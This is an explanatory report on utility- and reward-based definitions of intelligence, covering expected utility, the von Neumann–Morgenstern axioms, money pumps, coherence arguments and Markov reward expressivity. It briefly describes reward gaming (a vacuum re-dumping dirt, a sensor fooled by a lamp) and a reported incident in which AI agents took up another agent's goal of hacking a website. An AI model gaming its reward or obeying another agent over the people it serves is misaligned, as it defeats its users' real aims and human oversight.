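# Artificial intelligence as making things that achieve what we want: the idea behind utility-based definitions of intelligence

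## The idea and the terms it needs

Utility-based definitions of intelligence hold that a system is intelligent to the degree that it brings about the outcomes it aims at, where those aims are represented as numbers assigned to outcomes. These definitions come mostly from artificial intelligence (AI), the field that builds intelligent machines, and are based on what the machines are for. People build a route planner because they want to arrive on time, and a spam filter because they want a clean inbox. It seems natural to judge such systems by how well they achieve those results, and to call them intelligent when they do well.

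This idea is much older than computers. In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) traces it to Aristotle, who held that people deliberate about means and take the end as given. AI researchers have since tried to bring the idea closer to a definition, and three of their attempts are most relevant to this report.

The shortest definition is John McCarthy's. McCarthy, one of the earliest AI researchers, put an early version of a question-and-answer article for lay readers in an online archive in 1998. In the 2007 revision, *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, he calls intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The word "computational" excludes physical strength, which is mostly how a forklift helps its owner achieve goals. He adds that people, many animals and some machines have intelligence of different kinds and degrees, so the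 definition doesn't require a human brain. But a few lines later he asks whether there is a solid definition that doesn't depend on human intelligence, and answers "Not yet", because researchers cannot say in general which computational procedures they want to call intelligent. He also never says whose goals he means.

In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), Marcus Hutter wrote that the goal of AI systems should be to be useful to humans. The difficulty, he wrote, is that outside special cases nobody knows in advance either what the system should maximise or what surroundings it will work in. Chess is a special case because its rules define what counts as winning and what each move does, while a machine that runs a household has no such rules to follow. Hutter starts from the contested premise that most or all facets of intelligence amount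 to maximising some utility function, and builds a formal theory for the case where both that function and the surroundings are unknown.

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig (1995) account for evidence and chance in their description of an ideal rational agent. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, they describe an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected score on a "performance measure", given what it has observed so far and its built-in knowledge. Because the score is only expected, a rational action can turn out badly. In their example, a pedestrian crosses an empty street in Paris to greet a friend and is killed by a cargo door that fell off an airliner at 33,000 feet. Crossing was still rational. A pedestrian who could detect the falling door would have done better but, they argue, would not have been more rational. Crossing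 without looking would have been irrational, because a glance down the road improves the odds of crossing safely.

These three share the idea with many others. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers some seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers, and success at some goal or objective is among the recurring features. Many of the seventy mention no goal, so the collection shows that the idea is common, but not that it is right.

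### One turn of the loop

All the formal versions share a small vocabulary, and a wall thermostat is enough to introduce it.

An agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions. Russell applies the term to humans, robots, software, corporations, nations and thermostats. The environment is everything the agent acts on and receives observations from. A thermostat's environment includes the room, the weather, anyone who opens a window, and the heater it controls through a wire.

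Hutter divides the agent's lifetime into numbered cycles. In cycle $k$, the agent sends out an action $y_k$, the environment sends back an input $x_k$, and the agent updates its internal state before cycle $k+1$ begins. For example, a thermostat set to 20°C whose last reading was 18°C closes a switch, which is its action. The heater warms the room, and the sensor then reports 18.4°C, which is the input. The thermostat's internal state is just its latest reading, so it updates by replacing 18 with 18.4. Because 18.4 is still below 20, the switch stays closed in the next cycle. It opens some cycles later, once the reading passes 20.

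An outcome is the way things turn out after the agent has acted: here, a whole evening's temperatures together with the gas bill. A goal is an outcome, or an ordering of outcomes, that counts as success. "The room is at 20" picks out one sort of outcome, while "nearer to 20 is better, and between two equally comfortable evenings the cheaper one is better" puts all of them in order. A utility function goes a step further and gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes that somebody prefers. (Not every set of preferences fits into such numbers; John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out axioms for the ones that do.)

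The numbers matter most when the agent cannot be sure what its action will lead to. Expected utility is the average utility of an action's possible outcomes, with each outcome counted in proportion to its probability:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, u(o)$$

Here $a$ is an action, $o$ runs over the outcomes, $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability of an outcome given the action, and $u(o)$ is its utility. Suppose a heating controller that, unlike an ordinary thermostat, does this calculation must decide at six o'clock whether to heat a cool room that the evening sun may warm anyway. All the figures in this example are invented. A comfortable evening has utility 10, an overheated one 4 and a cold one 0. If the controller heats, comfort has a probability of 0.8 and overheating 0.2, which gives 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8. If it waits, comfort has a probability of 0.3 and cold 0.7, which gives 0.3 ×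 10 + 0.7 × 0 = 3, so it should heat.

The last term is reward, a number that the agent receives at each step and that measures how well it is doing. Hutter calls it "credit". He splits each input $x_k$ into an ordinary observation and a credit $c_k$, and the agent's task is to maximise the sum of future credits. A wall thermostat gets no reward, so fitting it into this scheme would mean adding one, such as a point for every minute that the room is within a degree of 20. The thermostat could then earn up to 240 points between six and ten in the evening.

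Reward and utility are easy to confuse because Hutter defines the agent's utility as a sum of rewards. But the outcome in the thermostat example is the temperature of the room, while the reward arrives through the agent's own inputs, so the two can differ. If the points depend on the sensor and someone puts a warm lamp next to it, the thermostat collects all 240 points while the room sits at 15 degrees. Russell and Norvig guard against a related problem by insisting that an outside observer, rather than the agent, set the standard of success, since some agents would delude themselves about how well they had done. Reward has nevertheless become the usual way to specify a goal in much of AI. Richard Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning (the branch of AI that trains agents by reward), said in an interview that AIhub published in 2021 that reward is the modern way to formulate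 a goal, and that a general computational ability to maximise reward is therefore intelligence "almost by definition".

### Whether a thermostat has a goal

So far we have assumed that 20 degrees is the thermostat's goal. But a thermostat contains a sensor, a threshold and a switch, and nothing that looks like a goal. This is a problem for McCarthy's definition, because if intelligence is part of an ability to achieve goals, we need to say which systems have goals.

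According to the programmer's blog series *7 John McCarthy Papers in 7 Weeks* (2012), McCarthy's paper *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* credits a thermostat with exactly three beliefs (the room is too hot, the room is too cold, the room is OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK.

For Russell and Norvig, a goal need not exist anywhere inside the agent, because it describes the measure by which other people judge the agent's design. A calculator's square-root key, for example, gives the right answer every time without containing any statement of what makes an answer right. They even count a clock as an agent, though a degenerate one with no observations, and don't fault it for still showing Californian time after its owner has flown to Australia. They treat "agent" as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. A later edition of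 *Intelligent Agents* adds that one could view a calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" on receiving "2 + 2 =", but that this would hardly help anyone understand calculators.

Sutton's answer is close to that remark about what helps. In a post of July 2016, and again in *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence* (2020), Sutton starts from McCarthy's sentence and asks what it takes to have a goal. He borrows his answer from Daniel Dennett, the philosopher who wrote *Intentional Systems* (1971). On this view, having a goal depends on the stance an observer takes towards a system. Someone who lives in the house does best to think of the thermostat as trying to keep the room at 20. This lets her predict, without knowing anything about switches, that the heating will come on when she opens a window. A technician repairing the thermostat gets no help from its goal and has to think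 about its parts. Sutton therefore adds to McCarthy's definition that a goal-achieving system is one that people understand more usefully through its outcomes than through its mechanisms.

This view is attractive because it lets us discuss the intelligence of a machine, an animal or a company without first finding a goal inside it. The drawback is that the resident can be right that the box achieves goals while the technician is also right that it only opens and closes a switch. If intelligence depends on having goals, it too varies with the observer, unlike a property such as mass.

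The observer cannot choose just any goal, however, because a badly chosen goal produces bad predictions. In *Math for AI Safety*, the mathematician Lionel Levine (2026) imagines wiring the thermostat's output to an air conditioner instead of a heater. Whenever the temperature drops, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner and the room gets colder still. The resident who relies on "it keeps the room at 20" will now be wrong, while the technician, who thinks in switches and wires, will be right. A person with the job of warming the room would notice the trouble within minutes and turn the machine off. This suggests treating "having a goal" as a matter of degree, measured by how much of the environment an experimenter can change before the goal stops predicting what the system brings about. The thermostat fails at the first change. Levine concludes that an agent that kept succeeding through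 such rewirings would need a model of which mechanism does what.

Levine points out that the same behaviour fits many different pairings of a goal with beliefs about the world, so even good predictions don't settle which pairing is right. An observer could say that the rewired thermostat aims to warm the room and falsely believes its wire leads to a heater. She could also say that it knows about the air conditioner and aims to make cool rooms cold. The thermostat's behaviour fits both descriptions, but the second is silly, and people can rule it out because they know why anyone makes thermostats.

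With thermostats this is mostly a game, but it becomes more serious with AI agents that browse the web, write code and carry out long projects. Levine grants that calculators and compilers have no goals of their own and serve those of their human operators. He finds Dennett's stance increasingly useful for AI agents, because when one books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. He also cites a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking the website Hugging Face after another AI agent, rather than a human, supplied it.

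### Three claims

With the terms in place, the thought that AI makes things that achieve what people want splits into three separate claims:

1. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals.
2. An intelligent machine achieves our goals.
3. Intelligence is worth having only when it serves a specified goal.

People easily confuse these three claims, but they differ in kind. The first proposes a meaning for a word. An engineer could find the second false by building a machine and observing it. The third is a value judgement that no experiment on a machine would settle.

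None of them implies the next. Intelligence could be the ability to achieve goals without intelligent machines achieving ours. The later edition of *Intelligent Agents* describes a vacuum cleaner, scored on the dirt it picks up, that can maximise its score by cleaning the floor, dumping the dirt back out and cleaning it again. Russell has since built a research programme on this gap between a machine's objectives and those of its users. Even if every intelligent machine served its owner faithfully, a mathematician could still value understanding a proof for its own sake, with no further goal. The definition doesn't follow from the claim that intelligence is worthless without a goal to serve, either. One could agree with the psychologist Lewis Terman, whom Legg and Hutter quote, that intelligence is the ability to carry on abstract thinking, and still see no value in abstract thinking until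 somebody finds a use for it.

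## From what someone wants to a utility function

McCarthy's definition is about goals, as is most everyday talk about what machines are for. The formal theories replace goals with utility functions. This requires assumptions that are easy to overlook but can be seen in an example as simple as buying a plane ticket.

### Three flights and two goals

A traveller has a meeting in another city and asks a software assistant to book her flight. She gives it two goals, to get there on time and not to spend too much. The assistant finds three flights (the figures are invented). Flight A costs €90 and has a 30% chance of arriving too late for the meeting. Flight B costs €160 and has a 5% chance of arriving too late, and flight C costs €400 and has a 1% chance.

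The assistant can't tell from her goals alone which flight to book. The goals conflict, since the cheapest flight is also the least punctual. And because every flight might be late, the assistant can't just rule out the ones that fail the first goal.

Ranking the goals doesn't help much. If punctuality comes first and price only breaks ties, the assistant books C, and it would still book C at €4,000. If price comes first, it books A, and it would still book A if B cost only one euro more. Hardly any traveller wants either of these assistants.

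The assistant doesn't yet know how much one goal is worth in terms of the other, so it asks how much she would pay to cut the risk of being late by ten percentage points. She says €50. At that rate, going from certainly late to certainly on time is worth ten times as much, or €500. The utility of an outcome is then minus the ticket price in euros, minus another 500 if she misses the start of the meeting.

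| Flight | Price | Chance of being late | Expected cost of lateness | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €90 | 30% | 0.30 × 500 = 150 | −240 |
| B | €160 | 5% | 0.05 × 500 = 25 | −185 |
| C | €400 | 1% | 0.01 × 500 = 5 | −405 |

B wins. The numbers are all negative because the example counts only costs.

Her answer of €50 doesn't have to be exact. B is the best of the three flights as long as lateness costs between €280 and €6,000. If the true cost were ten times her estimate, B would still be the right booking, but at half her estimate the assistant should have booked A. The same rule covers flights she never considered. A fourth flight at €130 with a 10% risk of lateness would score −180 and narrowly beat B.

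The multiplication assumes, though, that cutting the risk by ten percentage points is worth €50 whether the risk drops from 30% to 20% or from 10% to zero. Many people would pay more for the second reduction, because it makes them certain of arriving on time.

### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

In the 1940s von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out exactly which preferences fit this kind of arithmetic. Their theorem is about gambles, meaning sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Flight A, for instance, is a gamble with a 70% chance of "paid €90, on time" and a 30% chance of "paid €90, late". The theorem places four conditions, or axioms, on a person's preferences between gambles. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, explain them roughly as follows:

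1. Completeness: given any two gambles, she prefers one of them or is indifferent. Indifference counts as a judgement, but having no view does not.
2. Transitivity: if she likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then she likes X at least as much as Z.
3. Independence: if she prefers an apple to a banana, she also prefers a coin that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to the same coin with a banana on heads. The chocolate is the same either way, so it shouldn't matter.
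4. Continuity: if she ranks three gambles as best, middle and worst, then there is some mixture of the best and the worst that she likes exactly as much as the middle one.

The theorem says that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function $u$, giving each outcome a number, such that

$$X \succsim Y \iff \sum_i p_i\,u(x_i) \ge \sum_j q_j\,u(y_j)$$

The symbol $\succsim$ means "she likes at least as much as", and the sums are the expected utilities of the two gambles. Anyone whose preferences satisfy the axioms therefore chooses as if she were maximising expected utility, even if she never calculates it.

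Continuity also gives us a way to find the numbers. In the booking example, we assign the best outcome (pay €90, on time) a utility of 1 and the worst (pay €400, late) a utility of 0. To find the utility of "pay €160, on time", we ask the traveller to compare having it for sure with a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. Its utility is the chance of the best outcome at which she finds the two options equally good. If she is consistent with what she said about the €50, she will answer about 91%, so the utility is about 0.91.

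On the first scale the same outcome had a utility of −160. Nearly every number differs between the two scales, but both lead to the same choices. The numbers can differ because the theorem fixes the scale only up to a positive linear change. Anyone may multiply all the utilities by the same positive number and add any constant, much as one converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. A utility of zero therefore has no special meaning, and neither does "twice as much utility". Ratios of differences do have a meaning. On either scale, the gap between B and C is four times the gap between B and A. Each person's scale has its own zero and unit, so the theorem gives no way to add one traveller's utilities to another's.

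The independence axiom concerns how much someone will pay for certainty. Suppose a traveller, for whom every euro counts the same, would pay €50 to cut her risk of being late from 30% to 20%, but €200 to cut it from 10% to zero. Both payments reduce the risk by ten percentage points, so the axiom requires them to be equal. No single cost of lateness, whether 500 or any other number, fits both.

Psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky have shown that people often depart from the theory. Bowling and colleagues reply that having a goal is distinct from how people pursue it, and that their own results assume people can express their goals rationally. That is a fair answer to the complaint that people are bad at getting what they want, but it's less convincing for the traveller who has thought it over and still wants to pay more for certainty.

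### The money pump

The best-known argument for accepting the axioms is that people who break them lose money. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) illustrates this for transitivity with an agent that prefers bananas to apples, carrots to bananas, and apples to carrots, each strongly enough to pay a penny for the swap.

1. The agent has an apple. A trader offers a banana for the apple and a penny, and the agent accepts.
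2. The trader offers a carrot for the banana and a penny. The agent accepts again.
3. The trader offers the original apple for the carrot and a penny. The agent prefers apples to carrots, so it accepts.

The agent now has the apple it started with and is three pence poorer. Its preferences haven't changed, so the trader can repeat the same trades. This couldn't happen if the agent's preferences were transitive, because a series of trades that were each an improvement would never lead back to the apple.

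However, the money pump works only if the agent's preferences form a full circle. An agent that prefers bananas to apples and carrots to bananas, but is indifferent between carrots and apples, also breaks the axiom, yet it has no reason to pay for the third swap. An agent that foresees the whole sequence might also refuse the first trade, so philosophers look for pumps that work even on agents who know in advance what the trader will offer.

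People in AI safety use arguments like this, called coherence arguments, to predict that very capable AI systems will behave as expected utility maximisers. They reason that developers will work hard to make these systems competent, and that a competent system will avoid being money-pumped. Bales argues that this prediction is too strong. He reports that philosophers have found money pumps that exploit violations of completeness, transitivity and independence, but none for violations of continuity.

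The traveller who puts punctuality above any sum of money breaks continuity. She prefers an expensive ticket that guarantees she arrives on time to a cheaper one with even the smallest risk of lateness. A trader could charge her a penny to remove a 10% risk, and the same penny to remove a 0.01% risk. Each payment makes her less likely to be late, so she never suffers a guaranteed loss, even though her choices look foolish.

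Bales also doubts that competition removes every exploitable pattern. Many company boards still decide by majority vote, despite facing plenty of competition. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, then the board has circular preferences even though each member may be consistent. Presumably either nobody exploits these cycles or voting is worth the losses. Satisfying the axioms also doesn't protect anyone from lies and threats, which swindlers mostly rely on. Moreover, maximising expected utility exactly becomes computationally intractable once an agent describes the world in enough detail. Bales settles on the weaker claim that the pressure to be competent pushes AI systems towards approximating expected utility maximisers, particularly in situations they are likely to meet.

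The argument seems to show little more than that. The case for transitivity is much simpler for the booking assistant. If it kept rebooking from A to B to C and back to A, and paid a fee each time, the traveller would stop using it.

### Every behaviour maximises something

We can defend even the agent with the apple if, as Bales suggests, it cares about when it has things. It might want a banana more than an apple at the first trade, a carrot more than a banana at the second, and an apple more than a carrot at the third. An apple now and an apple two trades later are different outcomes, so these preferences are not circular, and on this description the agent got exactly what it wanted for the three pence it paid.

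Any behaviour can be described as maximising some utility function. If we assign positive utility to the actions an agent actually takes and zero to everything else, the agent is a perfect maximiser of that function. For example, a robot that only twitches maximises a utility function that favours those twitches.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this in 2018 to argue that coherence arguments do not show that an AI system will have goals. As the online reply *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* reconstructs his reasoning, any behaviour maximises some utility function but not all behaviour is directed at a goal, so maximising a utility function isn't enough for having a goal. The reply accepts the logic but holds that Shah overlooks a connection between the axioms and goal-directed behaviour. Grace (2021) also disagrees with him, arguing in *Coherence arguments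 imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that the arguments do push systems towards goal-directed behaviour. Shah answered that her argument works if one first assumes that the system cares about something fairly simple, but that this assumption already makes the system goal-directed.

Shah seems to be right on this narrow point. The theorem takes preferences as given, so we can't use it to determine whether a twitching robot has any. This also makes "this system maximises a utility function" useless by itself as a definition of intelligence, because a brick fits that description too.

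The description becomes informative once we limit what counts as an outcome. Suppose that only two things matter about a trip, the price and whether the traveller is late, and that every euro counts equally. An assistant that books A must then treat lateness as costing at most €280, while one that books C must treat it as costing at least €6,000. If the assistant books A on Monday and C on Tuesday from the same list of flights, no cost of lateness fits both bookings, so it isn't maximising any utility function of this kind.

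We can impose this limit only because we know what the traveller cares about. Bales makes the same point about advanced AI. A utility model predicts something only if we restrict the utility functions, and this requires real knowledge of the system. We also need to restrict the probabilities, because a strange enough belief can make any action look sensible, as with Levine's rewired thermostat.

### Preferences with gaps

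Completeness is probably the hardest of the four axioms to believe. Suppose the traveller can fly home through Vienna and have dinner with her sister, or fly direct and be back in time for her son's school play. She can't say which is better, and she still can't if the airline adds a €20 voucher to the Vienna ticket. This means she isn't indifferent between them, because if she were, the voucher would make her prefer the Vienna ticket.

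A trader might try to exploit this gap by offering her the direct flight in exchange for the Vienna ticket with the voucher. She doesn't prefer either, so she may well agree. The trader then offers her the Vienna ticket without the voucher in exchange for the direct flight. Again she has no preference, so she may agree. If she makes both trades, she has given up the €20 voucher and received nothing in return.

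But she can easily protect herself by never choosing something worse than an option she has already turned down. Thornley (2023) describes this policy in the discussion of his post *There Are No Coherence Theorems*, and it makes an agent with gaps immune to such pumps. The traveller has turned down the Vienna ticket with the voucher, so she refuses the one without it and keeps the direct flight. She never has to act against any of her preferences. The post points out that the conclusions of money-pump arguments are not theorems, because unlike the von Neumann–Morgenstern result, they depend on substantive assumptions about how the agent behaves. Thornley thinks a crucial one is probably false.

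Critics reply that such an agent will look to an observer as if it had complete preferences. The traveller picks the direct flight and sticks with it, just as she would if she valued it at least as highly as Vienna with the voucher. Bales suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds as a claim about how to model a system's behaviour, whereas he takes Thornley to be asking whether a system will actually decide by maximising expected utility. This distinction removes much of the apparent conflict, but not all of it, because the complete preferences that an observer attributes to the traveller depend on the order of the offers. If she had started with the direct flight and swapped it for Vienna, she would have seemed to value Vienna at least as highly.

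An assistant working on her behalf can ask whether she would rather see her sister or the play if it represents the gap in her preferences, but if it has to give every outcome a number, it will decide for her using a number she never supplied.

### What the numbers refer to

Another complaint is that nobody can work out what to want from a utility function. The 500 in the booking example came from the traveller's answer, and the assistant only did the multiplication. So it seems odd to say that she wants to maximise her utility, when her aim is to be at the meeting without spending too much.

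Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that they had practically defined utility as the thing for which calculating expected values is legitimate. Abel and Ho (2026) develop this idea in *The syntax and semantics of goals* by comparing goals to language. They say that a reward of "7" means nothing by itself. A utility or a reward is part of a notation, and its meaning lies in the preferences it refers to. Two utility functions with different numbers mean the same thing if they refer to the same preferences, just as an active and a passive sentence can describe the same event.

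Notation can still be very useful. The traveller answered one question about €50, which let the assistant rank three flights, add a fourth, and work out how wrong her answer would have to be to change the booking. But the notation can't correct mistakes or omissions in what she says. If she forgot to mention that she gets ill on early flights, the assistant will still book her on the 6 a.m. plane.

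Treating utility as notation also raises the practical question of whether a given notation can express every preference someone might have. Researchers have worked out much of the answer for reward.

### When rewards add up to a preference

In the booking example, each trip gets a single number at the end, whereas rewards arrive at every step. Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that maximising the expected sum of these rewards captures everything we mean by goals and purposes.

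If the person who gives out the rewards can remember everything that has happened, the hypothesis follows directly from the four axioms. Each step earns the change in utility that it brings about:

$$r(t;h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

Here $h$ is the history so far, $t$ is the new step, and $h \cdot t$ is the history with that step added. Buying ticket B takes the traveller's utility from 0 to −160, so the reward is −160. Arriving late takes it from −160 to −660, so the reward is −500. The rewards add up to −660, which is the utility of the whole trip.

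Histories get very long, so reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. This works for our traveller, because her penalty for being late is 500 whatever happened before, but not for a colleague whose boss forgives the first late arrival and fires him after the second. His penalty should be zero the first time and large the second, even though the event is the same.

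In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied how serious this limitation is. In their set-up, Alice has a task in mind and must write a reward function that will get a learning agent, Bob, to do it. One way to define a task is to list the acceptable policies, where a policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. A reward function captures the task if every acceptable policy earns more reward than every unacceptable one. In a stricter version, the acceptable policies must also earn equal reward. Abel and colleagues proved that some tasks have no such reward function. In their simplest example, Bob moves on a grid and must always go in the same direction, but he can choose which. Four policies do this, one for each direction, and no Markov reward function makes all four earn more than every other policy.

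A smaller case, similar to one that they draw, shows why. Bob visits two rooms in turn, and each has a red button and a green button. He must press the same colour in both rooms. Let $r_1$ and $g_1$ be the total rewards that he collects over time from pressing red or green in room 1, and $r_2$ and $g_2$ the same for room 2. Red in both rooms earns $r_1 + r_2$, and green in both earns $g_1 + g_2$. The two mixed policies earn $r_1 + g_2$ and $g_1 + r_2$. But

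$$(r_1 + r_2) + (g_1 + g_2) = (r_1 + g_2) + (g_1 + r_2)$$

so the matching policies can't both earn more than the mixed ones, whatever rewards Alice picks.

The problem also arises in random tasks. Abel and colleagues generated 200 for each setting they tried, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. Nearly every setting included some tasks that no reward could express, and such tasks were more common when the acceptable policies were very different from one another. People rarely want random tasks, so we can't infer from these results how often a real designer would run into trouble. Alice can use an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function whenever one exists and reports when there is none. But she has to know which environment Bob will be working in, because a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments and still have none that works in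 both.

Alice can often get around the difficulty by changing what Bob observes. If a light in room 2 shows which button he pressed in room 1, she can reward a match based on the latest step alone. She can also use two scores instead of one. The first gives +1 for red in room 1 and −1 for red in room 2, and the second reverses the signs. If she requires that neither total fall below zero, only policies that press the same button in both rooms pass. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) shows that several rewards together can always pick out a given set of policies of this simple kind.

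Bowling and colleagues went on to find the exact conditions under which a single Markov reward is enough. They start from preferences over histories of observations and actions, and they assume that one policy is better than another if, from some point on, one always prefers the histories that it produces. In addition to the four axioms they need a fifth, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Take any two histories and put the same step in front of both. This may shrink the preference between them by a factor between 0 and 1, which depends only on the step, but it may not reverse the preference. If and only if all five axioms hold, there are a reward $r$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ for each step such that

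$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

The utility of a history is the reward for its first step plus the discounted utility of the rest. Alice's preferences about Bob's buttons violate the fifth axiom. She wants the color in room 2 to match the color in room 1, so changing the first step reverses her preference about the second.

Some common ways of stating a goal break the original four instead. Suppose the traveller's employer requires staff to book the cheapest flight with at most a 5% risk of being late. The rule picks B over A. Now suppose there is a 90% chance that a colleague will drive her for free and get her there on time, so she has only a 10% chance of needing a ticket. Her overall risk of being late is 3% if she plans on A and 0.5% if she plans on B. Both are within the limit, so the rule now picks A, the cheaper flight. The colleague's offer is the same whichever flight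 she plans on, but it reverses the choice, which independence forbids. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with such constraints can also break continuity.

One could say that the employer's rule is irrational and should go, or that the reward hypothesis is false because people do have goals like these. Bowling and colleagues don't take sides, and say their aim was to state what the hypothesis requires. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes one drawback of accepting it, which is that a reward function can't encode goals that people can't compare or measure on a common scale, as in the traveller's choice between her sister and the school play.

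The theorem also covers the case where one person has the preferences and a machine does the work, as is normal with a booking assistant. The rewards must then depend on what that person observes. The traveller knows whether she reached her meeting on time, but the assistant may see nothing after the confirmation email. If its reward depends only on that email, its goal is different from hers.

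## Whether all intelligence is the pursuit of goals

The booking assistant obviously has a goal, because the traveller gave it one. It is less obvious what goal someone pursues when she recognises a face or sees why a proof works, and those look like intelligence too. If some intelligence has nothing to do with goals, then a theory of goal-seeking machines covers only part of the subject. Hutter holds that such a theory is enough. His argument is short:

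1. We can write most, if not all, known facets of intelligence as the maximising of some utility function.
2. Writing them this way leaves out nothing that makes them intelligent.
3. So it is sufficient to study goal-driven systems.

Hutter never states step 2, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it. The facets of intelligence he lists include creativity, pattern recognition, classification, deduction, building analogies, language and survival. He defends step 1 mostly by example, working through prediction, game playing, finding low values of a function and learning from examples. He treats classification as the same type of problem as prediction.

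### Turning tasks into scores

Suppose an agent has to guess each digit in a string of zeros and ones. In cycle $k$ its action $y_k$ is a guess at the digit $z_k$, and Hutter gives it the reward

$$c_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y_k = z_k \\ 0 & \text{if } y_k \neq z_k \end{cases}$$

If the string begins 0101 and the agent guesses 0111, it earns 1, 1, 0 and 1. It doesn't even need to see the digits, because it can infer from an unrewarded guess of 1 that the digit was 0. Over $m$ guesses,

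$$\text{expected total reward} = m - \text{expected number of errors}$$

so the agent that maximises reward is exactly the one that makes the fewest mistakes on average. If it knows the probabilities, it simply guesses the likelier digit every time, as the best possible predictor would.

Hutter's other example is function minimisation, the search for whatever gives the lowest value of some quantity. It covers the shortest route through a set of towns, the cheapest way to build a car, and the molecule that tastes most like strawberry. The agent tries an option $y_k$, the environment returns its value $f(y_k)$, and the reward is

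$$c_k = -\alpha_k f(y_k)$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the weight that the designer puts on try number $k$. The minus sign makes low values pay better.

Always picking the option that looks best right now can fail when an agent's choices affect what it finds out. It works for guessing digits because the guesses have no such effect. In Hutter's illustration, options 0 and 1 each have a hidden value of 1, 2, 3 or 4, all equally likely, and lower is better. The agent tries option 0 and gets 2. Option 1 has an expected value of 2.5, so an agent that looks only one try ahead will pick option 0 forever and never learn whether option 1 was a 1.

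Now suppose the agent has ten tries left and they all count equally. Sticking with option 0 gives a total of 20. If the agent tries option 1 once, it gets 2.5 on average and can then keep whichever option is lower, which averages 1.75 per try. The expected total is 2.5 + 9 × 1.75 = 18.25, so exploring is better. With only two tries left, exploring would be a mistake, because the expected total would be 4.25 instead of 4. This example is the best argument for Hutter's approach, because it shows that curiosity, which seems like a separate facet of intelligence, can follow from minimizing the total without being added separately.

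The instruction "find the minimum" doesn't determine the reward, because somebody still has to choose the weights. If the agent shows a person a series of paintings and the aim is for her to enjoy all of them, every try should count. A car maker cares only about the final design, so only the last try should count. Hutter points out a problem with counting only the last try. All the earlier rewards are zero, so an agent that doesn't already know its task has no reason to think that the low values it sees are good. Although the reward expresses the task perfectly, the agent can learn the task from it only if the whole search repeats many times.

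### What a score proves

These rewritings have more content than giving positive utility to whatever an agent happens to do, because Hutter's scores come from the task and an agent can do badly on them. They are also useful to an engineer, because they imply that a machine good at maximising whatever reward it is given could do every one of these jobs.

But they don't establish step 2. We could give a river a point for every metre it gets closer to the sea, and it would score very well. The points would measure where the water ends up, not why it gets there, and they wouldn't make the river intelligent. Similarly, two agents could both guess 0101 correctly and get the same score, even though only one worked it out, by noticing that the digits alternate, while the other had the four digits stored in memory.

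Hutter has a good reply to this. His agent must do well without knowing in advance what environment it is in, so stored answers won't help it much. The formal measure in the next section is based on that idea. But if we accept this reply, the agent's performance is intelligent because the agent can cope with unfamiliar environments, and the score is only a way to check for that ability.

Hutter's account of learning from examples supports this reading. A teacher shows the agent pairs, such as an object and its colour, and now and then leaves the colour blank and rewards the right answer. He argues that the agent learns the relation between objects and colours from the examples alone. The rewards only teach it to fill in the blanks, which takes very little information. Without examples, the rewards would have to supply all the information, and this would be slow. A win, loss or draw at the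 end of a chess game gives at most $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6, bits. So most of the agent's knowledge in this case comes from the examples, although the reward gives the agent a use for it.

Hutter also claims that his model has every important known property of intelligence, apart from the practical problem of computing it. For some abilities on his list, this is a prediction that they would appear in any agent good enough at maximising reward, rather than a restatement of the ability as a score. He writes that logical reasoning about the world plays "at best, an emergent role", and the agent would have to learn language from scratch.

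### The squirrel and its nuts

Two decades later, *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) turned that prediction into the hypothesis that intelligence and all its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. Hutter gives each task its own score, but on this stronger view a single simple reward can account for many abilities, provided the environment is rich enough.

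The main example in *Reward is enough* is a squirrel whose reward is to be less hungry. To keep its hunger down, it needs perception to identify good nuts, motor control to collect them, planning to decide where to hide them and memory to find them again. It also needs social intelligence to bluff about where the nuts are so that nobody steals them. The squirrel has a good memory because squirrels without one go hungry, not because having a good memory is a separate goal.

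TechTalks' *DeepMind scientists* (2021) quotes the key step in the argument, which is that natural environments are so complex that success in them takes sophisticated abilities, and so "any behaviour that maximises reward must necessarily exhibit those abilities". This is hard to deny because it is close to true by definition. For example, anything that masters an environment that requires memory must have memory.

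However, this argument depends mostly on the environment. In a cage with a bowl that is always full, the same squirrel could minimise its hunger with hardly any memory and no bluffing, so the same reward would no longer require intelligence. The argument also describes a perfect maximiser, and leaves open whether a real learner that starts with nothing would ever become one. McGill University's course slides present the paper as a thought experiment about whether the pursuit of reward could be one overarching way to formulate the problem, which seems a fair description of what the squirrel example can support.

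### One reward or several

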